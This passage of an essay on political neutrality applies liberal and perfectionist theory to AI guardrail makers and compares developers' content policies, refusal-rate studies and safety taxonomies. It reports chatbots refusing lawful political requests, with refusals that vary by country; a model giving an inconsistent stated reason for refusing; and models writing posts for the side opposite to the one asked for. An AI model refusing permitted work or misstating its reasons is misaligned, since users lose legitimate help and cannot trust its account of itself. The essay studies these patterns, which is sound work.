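Mandle reports that the political theorist Jacob Levy, at the conference where Appiah spoke, suggested that institutions other than the state have duties of neutrality within their own limited domains. An examination board, for example, may be a private charity, but it has to mark essays from religious and secular schools by the same standard, because impartial marking is its job and the schools may have no other board to turn to. A toolmaker would be in a similar position if most chatbots depended on its guardrail.

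The savings that lead deployers to share tools also encourage this kind of concentration. Patten describes a similar effect that can hurt people who resist a government's efforts to improve them. When some people give up a way of life, those who keep to it lose economies of scale, and the institutions they relied on weaken. If most schools accepted a popular guardrail's default definition, the few that wanted a stricter one would have to pay to maintain it on their own.

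Whether a deployer could get its content policy enforced at a tolerable cost without this toolmaker is a better measure of concentration than the number of products on the market. Forty guardrails would offer little choice if their developers had trained them all on the same few sets of labelled examples. Open models help because a deployer can keep and modify its own copy, but only if it has someone who knows how.

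A legal mandate would matter more than market share. Suppose a legislature required every chatbot for children to use a guardrail certified against one named taxonomy. The school would face a penalty for rejecting that taxonomy's definition of "sexual", so Gaus's argument about coercion would apply. The legislators would owe the school a justification first, but whoever wrote the definition would also be exercising public power and could no longer reply that customers are free to leave. Government grants would raise a milder fairness problem, since taxpayers who objected to the definition would help pay for it.

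### Neutral toward whom?

A warehouse company might run a chatbot that answers staff questions about shifts, pay and leave, with a guardrail that enforces the company's ban on all talk of unions. A union might use the same guardrail for its own advice chatbot, with a policy that lets people discuss unions freely. The toolmaker offers both deployers the same components, and the guardrail applies both policies equally accurately. But when a packer asks the warehouse chatbot whether a union could help her recover unpaid overtime, she gets a stock reply telling her to contact human resources.

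Here, being even-handed between deployers means siding with the employer against its staff. The packer had no part in writing the policy, and a union chatbot with the opposite policy does little to help her. The employer can reply that the chatbot is its own product, that it has no duty to advertise unions, and that she can look up the answer on her phone. This reply is much stronger if she knows that her employer blocked the subject, because otherwise she may think the chatbot had nothing useful to tell her and not look any further.

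The union is affected as well. It neither configures nor uses the warehouse chatbot, but it may lose a member.

| Toolmaker's rule | Employer | Staff | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce whatever each deployer writes | Gets the ban it wants | Can't ask about unions, and may not realise why | Runs its own chatbot as it likes, but loses a way to reach the staff |
| Never block lawful talk of unions | Loses control of its chatbot on this subject | Can ask freely | Runs its own chatbot as it likes and may gain members |
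| Enforce the ban, but tell users that the employer set it | Gets the ban, but not in secret | Know to ask elsewhere | Runs its own chatbot as it likes, and staff may come looking for it |

The disclosure rule denies employers little that they could fairly claim. An employer that objects to it wants secrecy as well as control, and a supplier has less reason to provide secrecy than control.

Toolmakers usually present neutrality as something they offer deployers, but end users have a stronger claim to it if the case for neutrality grows as people lose the power to leave. End users can't choose the guardrail and seldom know which one is running. Their claim also depends on how freely they accepted the deployer's authority. An adult who signs up for a monastery's study app has more or less asked for the monastery's rules. A packer who took a job because she needed wages has accepted her employer's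 authority less freely, as has a pupil, whose parents usually choose her school.

But the employer's ban probably falls outside what neutrality covers. The dispute is mainly about what employers may do to employees, which is a question of justice, although some people see solidarity with fellow workers as part of a good life. A toolmaker could therefore refuse to enforce the ban without breaking Dworkin's rule, but it would still be imposing its own view of justice on a customer who disagrees.

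### Why treat the good differently from justice?

People disagree about justice as well as about the good life. Critics of liberal neutrality therefore ask why disagreement should stop a government from promoting chastity but not from enforcing a disputed view of workers' rights. Philosophers call this the asymmetry objection.

Liberals often answer that only *reasonable* disagreement counts. According to Mandle's notes, Arneson replies that this doesn't help, however they define "reasonable". If the standard is demanding, reasonable people won't disagree much about the good life either, so there will be little to be neutral about. If it is lenient, they will disagree about so much that no specific principle of justice will be acceptable to them all.

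Gaus accepts the symmetry and concludes that a state may not enforce disputed views of justice either. According to Fowler and Stemplowska's *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (2014), the philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks this would leave governments with principles too abstract to guide any action. Quong's solution, which he explained to Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, is to separate two kinds of disagreement. A disagreement is *foundational* if the people involved share no standard for settling it, as when an atheist and a devout Catholic argue about sex before marriage. It is *justificatory* if they share a standard but draw different conclusions from it.

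One of Quong's examples of a justificatory disagreement is whether a government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony opposes this because he values religious freedom, and Sara supports it because she values equality of opportunity. Each accepts that the other's value matters but weighs it differently. So if Sara loses a fair vote, the law is still based on a value she cares about. Quong argues that reasonable disagreements about justice are always like this, because he defines reasonable people as those who want society to be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens.

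Fowler and Stemplowska think this leaves Quong with a dilemma, which they illustrate with a dispute about privacy at work. Alice and Rob both believe in freedom and equality, but Alice believes that such privacy is a political value and Rob denies it. If sharing the basic values is enough to make their disagreement justificatory, a law that protects privacy at work may still rest on a value that Rob rejects. People who share the basic values but differ over religion could then equally well agree to put religious questions to a vote. But if Alice and Rob must also share the more specific value, many ordinary disputes about justice turn out to be foundational. McDevitt (2016), who himself rejects perfectionism, objects in *An Argument For Anti-Perfectionism* that Quong's solution works only for idealised citizens.

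The objection seems to me too strong to dismiss, but a toolmaker has a problem even if Quong is right. The employer and the packer might both value freedom of association and an owner's right to run a business, and disagree only about how much weight each deserves. On Quong's view, a legislature could settle that disagreement by a fair vote, but a toolmaker's customers and their staff don't get a vote on its rules. The toolmaker has a stronger justification when it follows a law that a legislature has already made, for example by refusing to enforce the ban in a country that protects workers' right to discuss unions.

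### The case for promoting good lives

Perfectionists would remove the asymmetry by letting governments act on sound judgements about the good life as well as about justice. Joseph Raz made the best-known liberal argument for this. As Quong summarised it for Marshall, a good modern life is an autonomous one, in which a person is at least partly the author of her own story. She needs the mental ability to understand her choices, an adequate range of different options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. But autonomy has value only when she uses it to pursue something good. So a government should subsidise valuable activities and tax worthless ones, but leave people free to make harmless bad choices, because locking them up would cut them off from good options too.

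Patten replies that modern societies already contain thousands of options. Where people lack good ones, the cause is usually poverty or discrimination, which a government can tackle without favouring any way of life. The same reply works against a toolmaker that wants to improve people's options through one chatbot among many.

Quong's main objection is that if a government could hypnotise people so that they never thought of watching bad films, nobody would have to go to prison, and Raz's reason for restraint would disappear. Quong adds that subsidies are also manipulative, so anyone who opposes coercion for the sake of autonomy should oppose many subsidies. McDevitt thinks that the first objection does not damage Raz's argument and that Quong misreads Raz in the second. Billingham, in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, also argues that some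 forms of perfectionism can avoid the charge of manipulation.

Hypnosis is a far-fetched example for governments, but guardrails are closer to it. They withhold an answer without threatening anyone, and an end user who sees only a bland reply may never learn that anything was withheld. Raz's government has to hold back partly because punishment is clumsy. Guardrails are much more precise, so a toolmaker needs another reason to hold back.

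Sher gives a more general defence of perfectionism. Grill (2012) notes in *Neutrality as a Constraint on Political Reasoning* that Sher's book set out to rebut the main reasons for denying that a state may promote the good, and then to develop a conception of the good worth promoting. Sher answers the worry about manipulation by arguing that all governments shape people's preferences and incentives, intentionally or not, and that doing so on purpose takes away no more autonomy. A toolmaker could similarly argue that somebody has to choose the default thresholds, and since these will influence what people read, the toolmaker may as well choose ones that do readers good.

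Many people will still think the purpose matters. Jeremy Waldron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that deliberately changing people's incentives insults them by treating them as unable to decide a moral question on its merits. Quong calls this paternalistic and thinks it is presumptively wrong for competent adults but not for young children. That exception helps justify the school's guardrails for its youngest pupils, but not the warehouse's. Perfectionists answer that assuming people sometimes make mistakes doesn't insult them, since a state assumes the same whenever it enforces a disputed view of justice.

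Some perfectionists also want neutrality within limits. Steven Wall's *restricted neutrality principle*, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies when two or more ideals of the good are available in a society, have followers there, and cannot be ranked by reason. A state that promotes the good should then support them equally, although it may still favour any of them over a worthless way of life. According to Mandle, Wall's reason is that choosing between equally good ideals would be arbitrary and so unjust. *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* (2024) argues on perfectionist grounds for neutrality in some areas of life but not others, using religion, language and speech as examples.

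If neither reticence nor frankness about sex is the better ideal, a perfectionist toolmaker following Wall's principle would support the school and the charity equally. But someone at the company has to decide which ideals are good enough to deserve support, and the school will want to know who makes that decision.

Mang tries to avoid controversial rankings. He would let a state rely on cautious judgements that he thinks everyone should accept beyond reasonable doubt, such as that hard-drug addiction seriously harms "most, if not all, people". He would also have the state support many valuable ways of life, mostly through subsidies rather than force. A toolmaker could defend quite a few default categories this way, including one for content that encourages addiction. The condom question is harder because the school and the charity can agree that infections are bad for people and still disagree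 about what a fourteen-year-old should hear from an app.

### Two ways to respect people

Neutralists often argue that favouring one conception of the good disrespects people who hold another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of this idea.

- *Respect for people's reasoning*: a state must respect citizens' capacity to examine and revise their beliefs, and must give them valid reasons for favouring a way of life.
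- *Respect for people's doctrines*: a state must also respect the beliefs themselves, if citizens reached them reasonably and the beliefs are part of their sense of who they are.

A perfectionist can accept the first reading, because a government that openly argues for a good way of life appeals to its citizens' reason. The second reading supports neutrality more strongly, but how strongly depends on what "reasonably" means. If it requires people to keep testing their beliefs against new evidence, many conceptions of the good lose their protection. If any sincere search for meaning is enough, a life guided by astrology deserves full respect, and that respect seems to have little to do with people's capacity to reason.

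A toolmaker founded by public-health doctors might announce that frank information about sex helps people live better lives, publish its reasons, and sell a guardrail that never blocks accurate health advice. Under the second reading, it may be disrespecting the school's beliefs. Under the first, it has treated the school well, and the school can read the argument, reject it and buy something else. The school might even prefer this company to one that called itself neutral but had the same outlook hidden in its training data.

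I think such a company wrongs nobody as long as deployers have real alternatives. But its openness helps end users less. A pupil who gets a frank answer, or a packer who gets a stock reply, has usually not read the supplier's statement of values, so nobody has given her any reasons. A short explanation with each refusal would partly fix this.

The founders could also be mistaken about what is good for people they will never meet. Political philosophers have the same worry about governments. Friendship is plainly good, for example, but a state that tried to promote it directly might do more harm than good. Perfectionists reply that a state too incompetent to promote the good may also be too incompetent to enforce justice. A government can't give up on justice for that reason, but a toolmaker can often leave judgements about both justice and the good to people who know the users better.

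### A buyer that demands neutrality

A toolmaker with no moral duty to be neutral can still commit to neutrality in a contract. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), the head of the White House budget office, then told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* how to apply the order when they buy large language models.

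The order sets out two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires them to be nonpartisan tools. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the end user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

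Vought's memo, dated 11 December 2025, turns these principles into contract terms. Agencies must put them into every new order for a language model and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had explained them in a letter about its purchasing.

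The rules concern language models that generate text, so a guardrail that returns only a score probably falls outside them unless an agency chooses to include it. But agencies may ask a vendor what kinds of output its safety filters restrict, and a reseller what classifiers and filters it has added to someone else's model. A toolmaker's taxonomy could therefore appear on another company's disclosure form even if the toolmaker has never sold anything to the government. Agencies don't need the contract terms for models with a free, open-source licence, but they should still check those models against the principles.

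The word "intentionally" ties the neutrality principle to aims and justifications. If a guardrail favours the charity's view of sex because its training examples happened to come from clinics, nobody has intentionally encoded that view. The evidence that agencies can request fits neutrality of treatment better, since it includes tests that compare a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. A vendor could do badly on such a test and still deny violating the principle. Vendors don't have to show neutrality of effects, which would mean that their models leave rival outlooks equally successful.

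The order makes an unusual exception for judgements that users can readily see. This lets a vendor take sides openly, much as the doctors' company does, and it protects the end user rather than the agency that pays. The order's title is less even-handed than its principle, which covers ideological dogmas of every kind. The word "woke" in the title gives vendors a good idea of which dogmas their customer will look for.

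Suppose two vendors each supply a federal health agency with a chatbot whose filter blocks instructions for using condoms. The first vendor added the filter to avoid embarrassing complaints, and the second added it because it believes contraception is wrong. Neither tells the users. The filters block the same answers, but only the second vendor has broken the neutrality principle, and the agency would have to uncover that vendor's motives to prove it.

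## How far do companies' content policies differ?

The school and the charity are imaginary, and a toolmaker's real customers might disagree less. If nearly every organisation banned the same things, a shared guardrail could enforce those rules and few deployers would object.

Most of the evidence concerns companies that develop AI models. They publish rules about what customers may do with a model, and many also run their own chatbots. Because they sell to almost everybody, their rules probably differ less than those of a school, a sexual-health charity and a tabloid newspaper would. But two companies can also write very different rules without disagreeing morally, perhaps because one has more lawyers or sells a different product.

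### Thirty policies and 127 bans

An acceptable use policy is a legally binding list of things customers may not do with a model, such as write malware or harass someone. For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected 30 developers' policies as of April 2024, identified 127 distinct bans in them, and recorded which bans each policy explicitly mentions.

Anthropic's policy contains 69 of the bans, the most of any developer. Cohere and OpenAI have 46 each, Perplexity has 12, Together has 7, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates has 6. The developers also differ in what they ban.

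| Subject | Developers with an explicit ban | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 of 30 | AI21 Labs and Inflection ban all of it; TII bans only verifiable falsehoods meant to cause harm |
| Child harm or child sexual abuse material | 21 | The others rely on general bans on illegal content |
| Political content, such as campaigning and lobbying | 9 | All nine are start-ups, including Anthropic and OpenAI; Amazon, Google and Meta have no such ban |
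| Weapons | 7 | Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are among the seven; Google is not |
| Eating disorders | 4 | Only Character.AI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral |
| Sexual content | No single count | Adept, DeepSeek and Together ban some kinds broadly; Meta and Mistral ban only content about prostitution or sexual violence |

All 30 policies forbid illegal content, including those of the nine developers for which the table shows no specific ban on child abuse. More than 40 of the 127 bans concern things that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud and defamation, so a missing ban often means only that the drafters relied on a general clause. Klyman also put two bans in the same category only if their wording was nearly identical, so bans that use different words are listed separately.

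General clauses don't cover every subject that a policy leaves out, though. Political campaigning is usually legal, and so is most writing that encourages anorexia. A developer that doesn't mention these subjects has probably left its customers free to use the model for them, whether or not anyone there thought about it.

### How to measure agreement

Klyman compares two policies by the share of the 127 categories on which they match. They match on a category if both ban it or if neither does. Suppose both policies contain *a* bans, neither contains *d* of them, and only one policy contains each of the rest. Then:

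agreement = (*a* + *d*) / 127

Two policies with no bans in common can still have high agreement, because *d* is very large for short policies. If one has 7 bans and the other has 6, they differ on 13 categories and match on the other 114, so their agreement is 114/127, or about 0.90. A better measure for many purposes is their overlap, which is the number of shared bans divided by the number that appear in at least one policy. Here it is 0/13, or zero.

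| Bans in each policy | Shared bans | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 0 | 114/127 = 0.90 | 0/13 = 0 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 116/127 = 0.91 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| 46 and 46 | 30 | 95/127 = 0.75 | 30/62 = 0.48 |

The pairs are invented, but 7 and 6 are the totals for Together and TII. Klyman groups those two among highly similar policies, with agreement above 0.9. They could reach that figure with only one ban in common, while two long policies that share 30 bans would score much lower.

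Overlap has a weakness too, because it ignores shared permissions. If two companies both decide to allow political campaigning, overlap doesn't count that important agreement. But counting every silence as agreement is worse, because the data don't distinguish a decision to allow something from a failure to mention it.

Klyman's main finding still holds after the correction. For example, Anthropic's agreement with Cohere is below 0.6. Anthropic's policy contains 69 bans and Cohere's contains 46, so a score that low means they share at most 32. At least 14 of Cohere's bans are therefore missing from Anthropic's policy, even though it is the longest in the study, and at least 37 of Anthropic's are missing from Cohere's. Some of these gaps will be differences in wording, but probably not all.

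### One host, many policies

The variation causes a practical problem for cloud providers, which host models from many developers. In 2024, Amazon Web Services offered models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI as well as Amazon's own. The agreement score between Anthropic's content policy and each of the other six developers' policies was below 0.6.

A provider in this position could enforce each developer's policy separately, but it would need different filters for different models and staff who understood several sets of rules. Klyman found little evidence that any provider had built such a system.

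A single policy could satisfy every developer only by applying the strictest rule on each subject to every model, so customers would lose any use that even one developer bans. Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI ban political content, so a candidate's campaign team could no longer use Meta's model to draft leaflets, even though Meta doesn't object. Cohere, Meta and Mistral ban content that promotes eating disorders, so that rule would also apply to Anthropic's customers.

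A toolmaker that tried to please everyone by combining all their bans into one fixed set of rules would get the same result. The rules would favour whoever wants the most content blocked, so the school could accept the guardrail but the charity couldn't.

### Same headings, different contents

Companies agree much more about general headings than about what belongs under them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares 16 policies from nine developers, grouped into 13 sets, along with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers arranged every risk they found in a four-level hierarchy of 4 broad areas, 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 specific risks.

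All 13 sets of company policies mention harassment, invasions of privacy, sensitive data and crime. All but one mention child sexual abuse. But harassment alone splits into 11 specific risks, including bullying, trolling, cursing and publishing someone's private details, and no company names more than six of them.

Companies can forbid very different things under the same category. Under "celebrating suffering", Cohere forbids belittling victims, Mistral forbids denying atrocities such as the Holocaust, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu forbid glorifying wars of aggression. Each rule makes sense, but a guardrail trained on one would be little use for enforcing another.

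Four of the 45 categories, including "disrupting social order" and "offensive language", appear only in the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu. One category appears in no company's policy: harm to workers, such as undermining their rights or subjecting them to excessive surveillance, which an American executive order of October 2023 had listed as a concern. None of these policies would support the warehouse packer who wanted to ask about unions. A toolmaker that chose its categories by surveying company policies would also leave out harm to workers.

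The researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because their policies were too general to analyse. The sample therefore overrepresents companies that write detailed rules, and it can't show how many companies have only general ones.

Social media companies have had longer to settle on common rules, but their policies still differ. *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) examines online platforms' moderation policies in depth. *Decoding Content Moderation*, a UChicago Computer Science article about that research, explains that American law doesn't dictate how platforms moderate, so each writes its own policy and there is very little consistency. If companies under the same law differ this much, legal differences between countries can't fully explain why policies vary.

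### What has changed since 2024

Developers often revise their rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* reports that between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI dropped its bans on depicting violence and on military uses while adding detail about political manipulation. Klyman cites reports that the company removed the military ban to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

Later comparisons cover fewer companies but still find wide differences. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) examines the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. It reports substantial variation in how strict and how specific the restrictions are.

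The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that promotes free expression, had collected the terms of eight companies a few months earlier. Seven banned hate speech and disinformation in some form. The eighth, xAI, had no rule on hate speech and only asked users not to mislead people about where the model's output came from. In 2024 Klyman had listed xAI's Grok-1 among the models released without any acceptable use policy, so the company had since added terms but kept them permissive.

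The seven bans are mostly vague. Only Mistral listed exactly which groups its hate speech rule protects, but it used an open-ended list in another document. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral gave some indication of what they count as disinformation, while Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI banned it without defining it.

EU DisinfoLab's *Terms of (dis)service* (2025) compares the written policies of 11 chatbots and reaches a similar conclusion. Some policies don't mention misinformation, those that do rarely define it, and most tell users to check the facts themselves. The stricter bans tend to concern hate speech, which the companies present as a legal matter. Sessa, who wrote the comparison, warns that it may have gaps because the public documents vary so much in clarity and format. She did not test how the chatbots answered.

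When a policy bans something without defining it, a guardrail has very little to apply. Suppose a user asks for a post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. Under a rule against "misinformation", one reader might block the request because the claim is unproven, and another might allow it because serious people still debate it. The rule doesn't settle the question, so the decision depends on whoever trained the guardrail.

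### How the models behave

The Future of Free Speech put that request, and others like it, to eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025. Each model received the same 64 lawful but controversial prompts, on subjects such as reparations for racism, transgender athletes and whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The researchers asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting a view in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if it declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

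| Model | Arguments accepted | Posts accepted | All accepted | All accepted in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
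| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each answered 51 of the 64 prompts, but they refused different ones. GPT-5 answered every request for arguments and refused only requests for posts. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered both kinds of request at about the same rate, and the five requests for arguments it refused, out of 24, were all on subjects that are sensitive in China. As with Klyman's agreement scores, a single number can make two quite different policies look alike.

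The companies' written rules did not predict these results well. Mistral and Meta both ban hate speech and disinformation, yet their models accepted almost as many prompts as the model from xAI, which has no such bans. The changes since 2024 are also too large to attribute to new moral convictions. Google's acceptance rate roughly doubled in about eighteen months, probably because its engineers retrained the model to refuse less, although the think tank had also changed its set of prompts.

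These figures are rough. The researchers sent each prompt once, in English, with no follow-up, and chose the topics themselves. One different answer would move a model's total by about 1.6 percentage points.

Models can also fail to do what a user asks without refusing, so counting only refusals misses some failures. In a companion chapter from The Future of Free Speech (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton turned news headlines into opinion questions on 19 issues and asked a GPT model and a DeepSeek model for social media posts on both sides. Neither model refused any request, but when asked for a post answering "no", each wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time. Another AI model judged which side each post took, so some of these apparent switches may be judging errors.

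Models can also treat content differently by attaching warnings to it. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books. People had formally challenged half of the books in American schools or libraries, most often over sexual content. The models refused in only 30 of 40,800 answers, but all six attached warnings to the challenged books more often than to the others. The gap ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude to 15.3 for Gemini, with the two Chinese models in between. Parents at the religious school might welcome those warnings, while a librarian might find them prejudicial.

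### Criticising governments

The largest of these tests to cover political speech is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026, researchers sent ten models seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. They repeated every request five times and got 13,524 usable answers.

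Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them.

| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A protest flyer or a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
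| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or arguments endorsing violence | 94% | 92% |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant. After allowing for variation between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, though the size of the effect is uncertain (confidence interval 2.8 to 27).

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. In some refusals, it cited a rule against criticising any political leader, which the flyers about Trump and Charles contradict. The Board cautions that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

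The averages conceal large differences between models.

- Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones.
- Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 30%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 1% to 30%.
- GPT-5.2 refused about equally often, at 23% and 24%.
- Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

Google makes both Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, and its view about criticising the Thai monarchy probably didn't change between training them.

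Local law doesn't explain all the results either. Taiwan has strong protection for free speech, but Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about its authorities, compared with an average of 47.5% for the other four permissive places. The models may have learned from their training text that Taiwan is a sensitive subject. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on separate research, published in *Nature* in May 2026, that supports this kind of explanation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one if they asked in English, but that it depends on the definition if they asked in Chinese. They attribute such differences to training text that governments have already influenced, though they found no evidence of governments deliberately targeting chatbots.

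The Board's test has several limits. Its researchers wrote all the requests in English, sent them from Australia, picked the ten places by hand and used only seven templates. The researchers can't say what caused the refusals, and the companies have since released newer models.

They also switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so the results describe only the models. A guardrail can block a model's answer, but it can't supply one that the model refused to write. A human-rights group in Brisbane might configure its guardrail to allow all political criticism and still get no flyer about Saudi Arabia.

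### Why the policies differ

Only some of this variation reflects disagreement about right and wrong. The causes are easiest to separate when the things compared have something in common, such as two documents from the same company or two companies under the same country's law.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Law | Baidu and DeepSeek ban content that subverts state power, in wording taken from China's official safety requirements |
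| Liability | Eight developers restrict medical advice; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also restrict legal and financial advice |
| Product type | ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, bans tricking people out of their passwords; Stability AI, known for images, bans nude pictures made without consent |
| Competition | Twenty-two of the 30 developers ban customers from training other models on the output or building a rival service |
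| Drafting | Meta's licence for its Llama models lists far more risks than the terms for its own chatbot |
| Moral disagreement | Meta and Mistral allow sexual content that Adept, DeepSeek and Together ban |

Drafting probably explains more of the differences between policies than any other cause. Meta wrote both its licence and its chatbot terms, so a difference in values can't account for the gap between them. The rules can also be hard to find. When AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, reviewed chatbot terms, the link for Microsoft's Copilot led to a marketing page, and Google's terms for Gemini pointed to a list that led back to the same terms.

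Liability affects how long a policy is as well as what it covers. Klyman argues that these policies shift responsibility from the developer to the user, and a longer list of bans shifts more of it. Developers that let anyone download their models average 24.5 bans, against 20 for those that don't. One explanation he offers is that they often can't enforce the bans, so adding another has little downside for them. He also suggests that fear of bad publicity may help explain why more developers name misinformation than child abuse.

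Some causes are harder to separate from morality. DeepSeek can truthfully say that it bans attacks on the socialist system because the law requires it to, which is a neutral reason under the justification test. But the legislators who made the rule had a view about which political beliefs people should hold, and that view affects customers in other countries who don't live under the law.

Even the clearest moral example, sexual content, is open to doubt, because outsiders seldom know why a company restricts it. Together may ban some of it because its managers disapprove of it or because it would embarrass its business customers.

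Many of the remaining disagreements are also about justice or safety, not the good life. A company that bans political campaigning is usually worried about manipulated elections, and one that bans help with weapons is worried about people getting killed. Neither has to think campaigning or hunting is a bad way to spend one's time. Liberal neutrality directly concerns a smaller group of disagreements, and the best example in these policies is sexual content. But sex is one of the areas where Patten thinks the reason to be neutral is strongest.

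Model developers write rules for general use, so it is easy to overlook specialised deployers like the charity. The Future of Free Speech, which wants chatbots to answer more, excludes narrow services such as customer support from its criticism and accepts that strict controls often suit them. The same exemption could apply to a tutoring app for twelve-year-olds. A specialised deployer's strict policy may reflect the product's purpose as much as anyone's beliefs.

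The reason a deployer's policy differs from others affects what the deployer can complain about to the toolmaker. Suppose a bank and the religious school both want a guardrail that blocks every mention of contraception. The bank wants it because its lawyers want the chatbot to discuss only mortgages, and the school wants it because of its beliefs about sex and family. If the toolmaker supports neither request, both have to find a workaround and can complain about the inconvenience. The school can also complain that the product works better for people who don't share its beliefs.

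## Do the built-in categories take a moral side?

Three published taxonomies show how different a deployer's starting point can be.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the 12 hazards on a list from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. The list was written for testing chatbots, but toolmakers also build guardrails around it. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the default list for Llama Guard 4 covers the same 12 subjects and adds separate categories for elections and the abuse of code-running tools. The Chinese company Ant Group wrote a different list for *SingGuard*, with 8 dimensions and 27 categories, including one dimension and one category labeled "benign". Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has 9 dimensions and 28 categories.

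### Line by line

| Subject | MLCommons | SingGuard | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt for groups | Forbids demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics; allows it for their profession, politics or criminal record | Forbids attacks on identity and claims that one group is superior | Forbids insulting language against any person or group |
| Politics | No category | Five categories, including advocacy of fundamental political change and malicious caricature of leaders | Incitement to riots and illegal assemblies; ideologies that advocate violence or overthrow |
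| Lawful sexual content | Forbids pornography and erotic chat; allows clinical description and encouragement of consensual sex | Forbids explicit depiction, strong innuendo and "extreme" fetish discussion | No category beyond obscene and illegal material |
| Smoking | Allows encouragement | No category | Forbids encouraging minors to smoke, drink or skip school |
| Cruelty to animals | One example under violent crimes | Three categories | No category |
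| Character and belief | No category | Superstition, pseudoscience, "distorted relationship beliefs" | Cheating, extreme selfishness |

MLCommons mainly protects people from contempt for who they are, while YuFeng-XGuard mainly protects them from abuse. Suppose one user asks for a rant calling lawyers parasites, and another asks for a calm essay arguing that one ethnic group is less intelligent than the rest. MLCommons allows the rant, because being a lawyer isn't a sensitive personal characteristic, but forbids the essay. Under YuFeng-XGuard's definitions, the rant is a violation, but the essay fits the hate-speech categories only if it counts as defamation.

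Under "specialized advice", MLCommons accepts medical advice with a disclaimer, and its annotators check only that the disclaimer is there, not whether the advice is right. The default wording of the same category in Meta's Llama Guard prohibits all specialized medical advice. The charity's helpline would have to add a disclaimer to its medical answers to follow the MLCommons rule, and would probably have to drop or rewrite the category to use Llama Guard.

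Chinese law surely has some influence on SingGuard's political categories, but it doesn't seem to explain them fully, because YuFeng-XGuard is also Chinese and has no category for mocking leaders or distorting history. Its developers took their list from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark, because they thought that creating their own standard might introduce biases. Borrowing a list keeps a developer's own biases out, but it brings in the biases of whoever wrote the list.

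### What is missing

None of the three lists has a category for blasphemy, immodest dress or disrespect for elders. SingGuard's entry on "provocative presentation" might catch some immodest pictures. YuFeng-XGuard's "social ethics" category covers breaches of widely accepted moral standards, so it might include a son mocking his father. Lack of interest doesn't explain why blasphemy is missing, because the Pew Research Center counted 79 countries and territories with laws against it in 2019.

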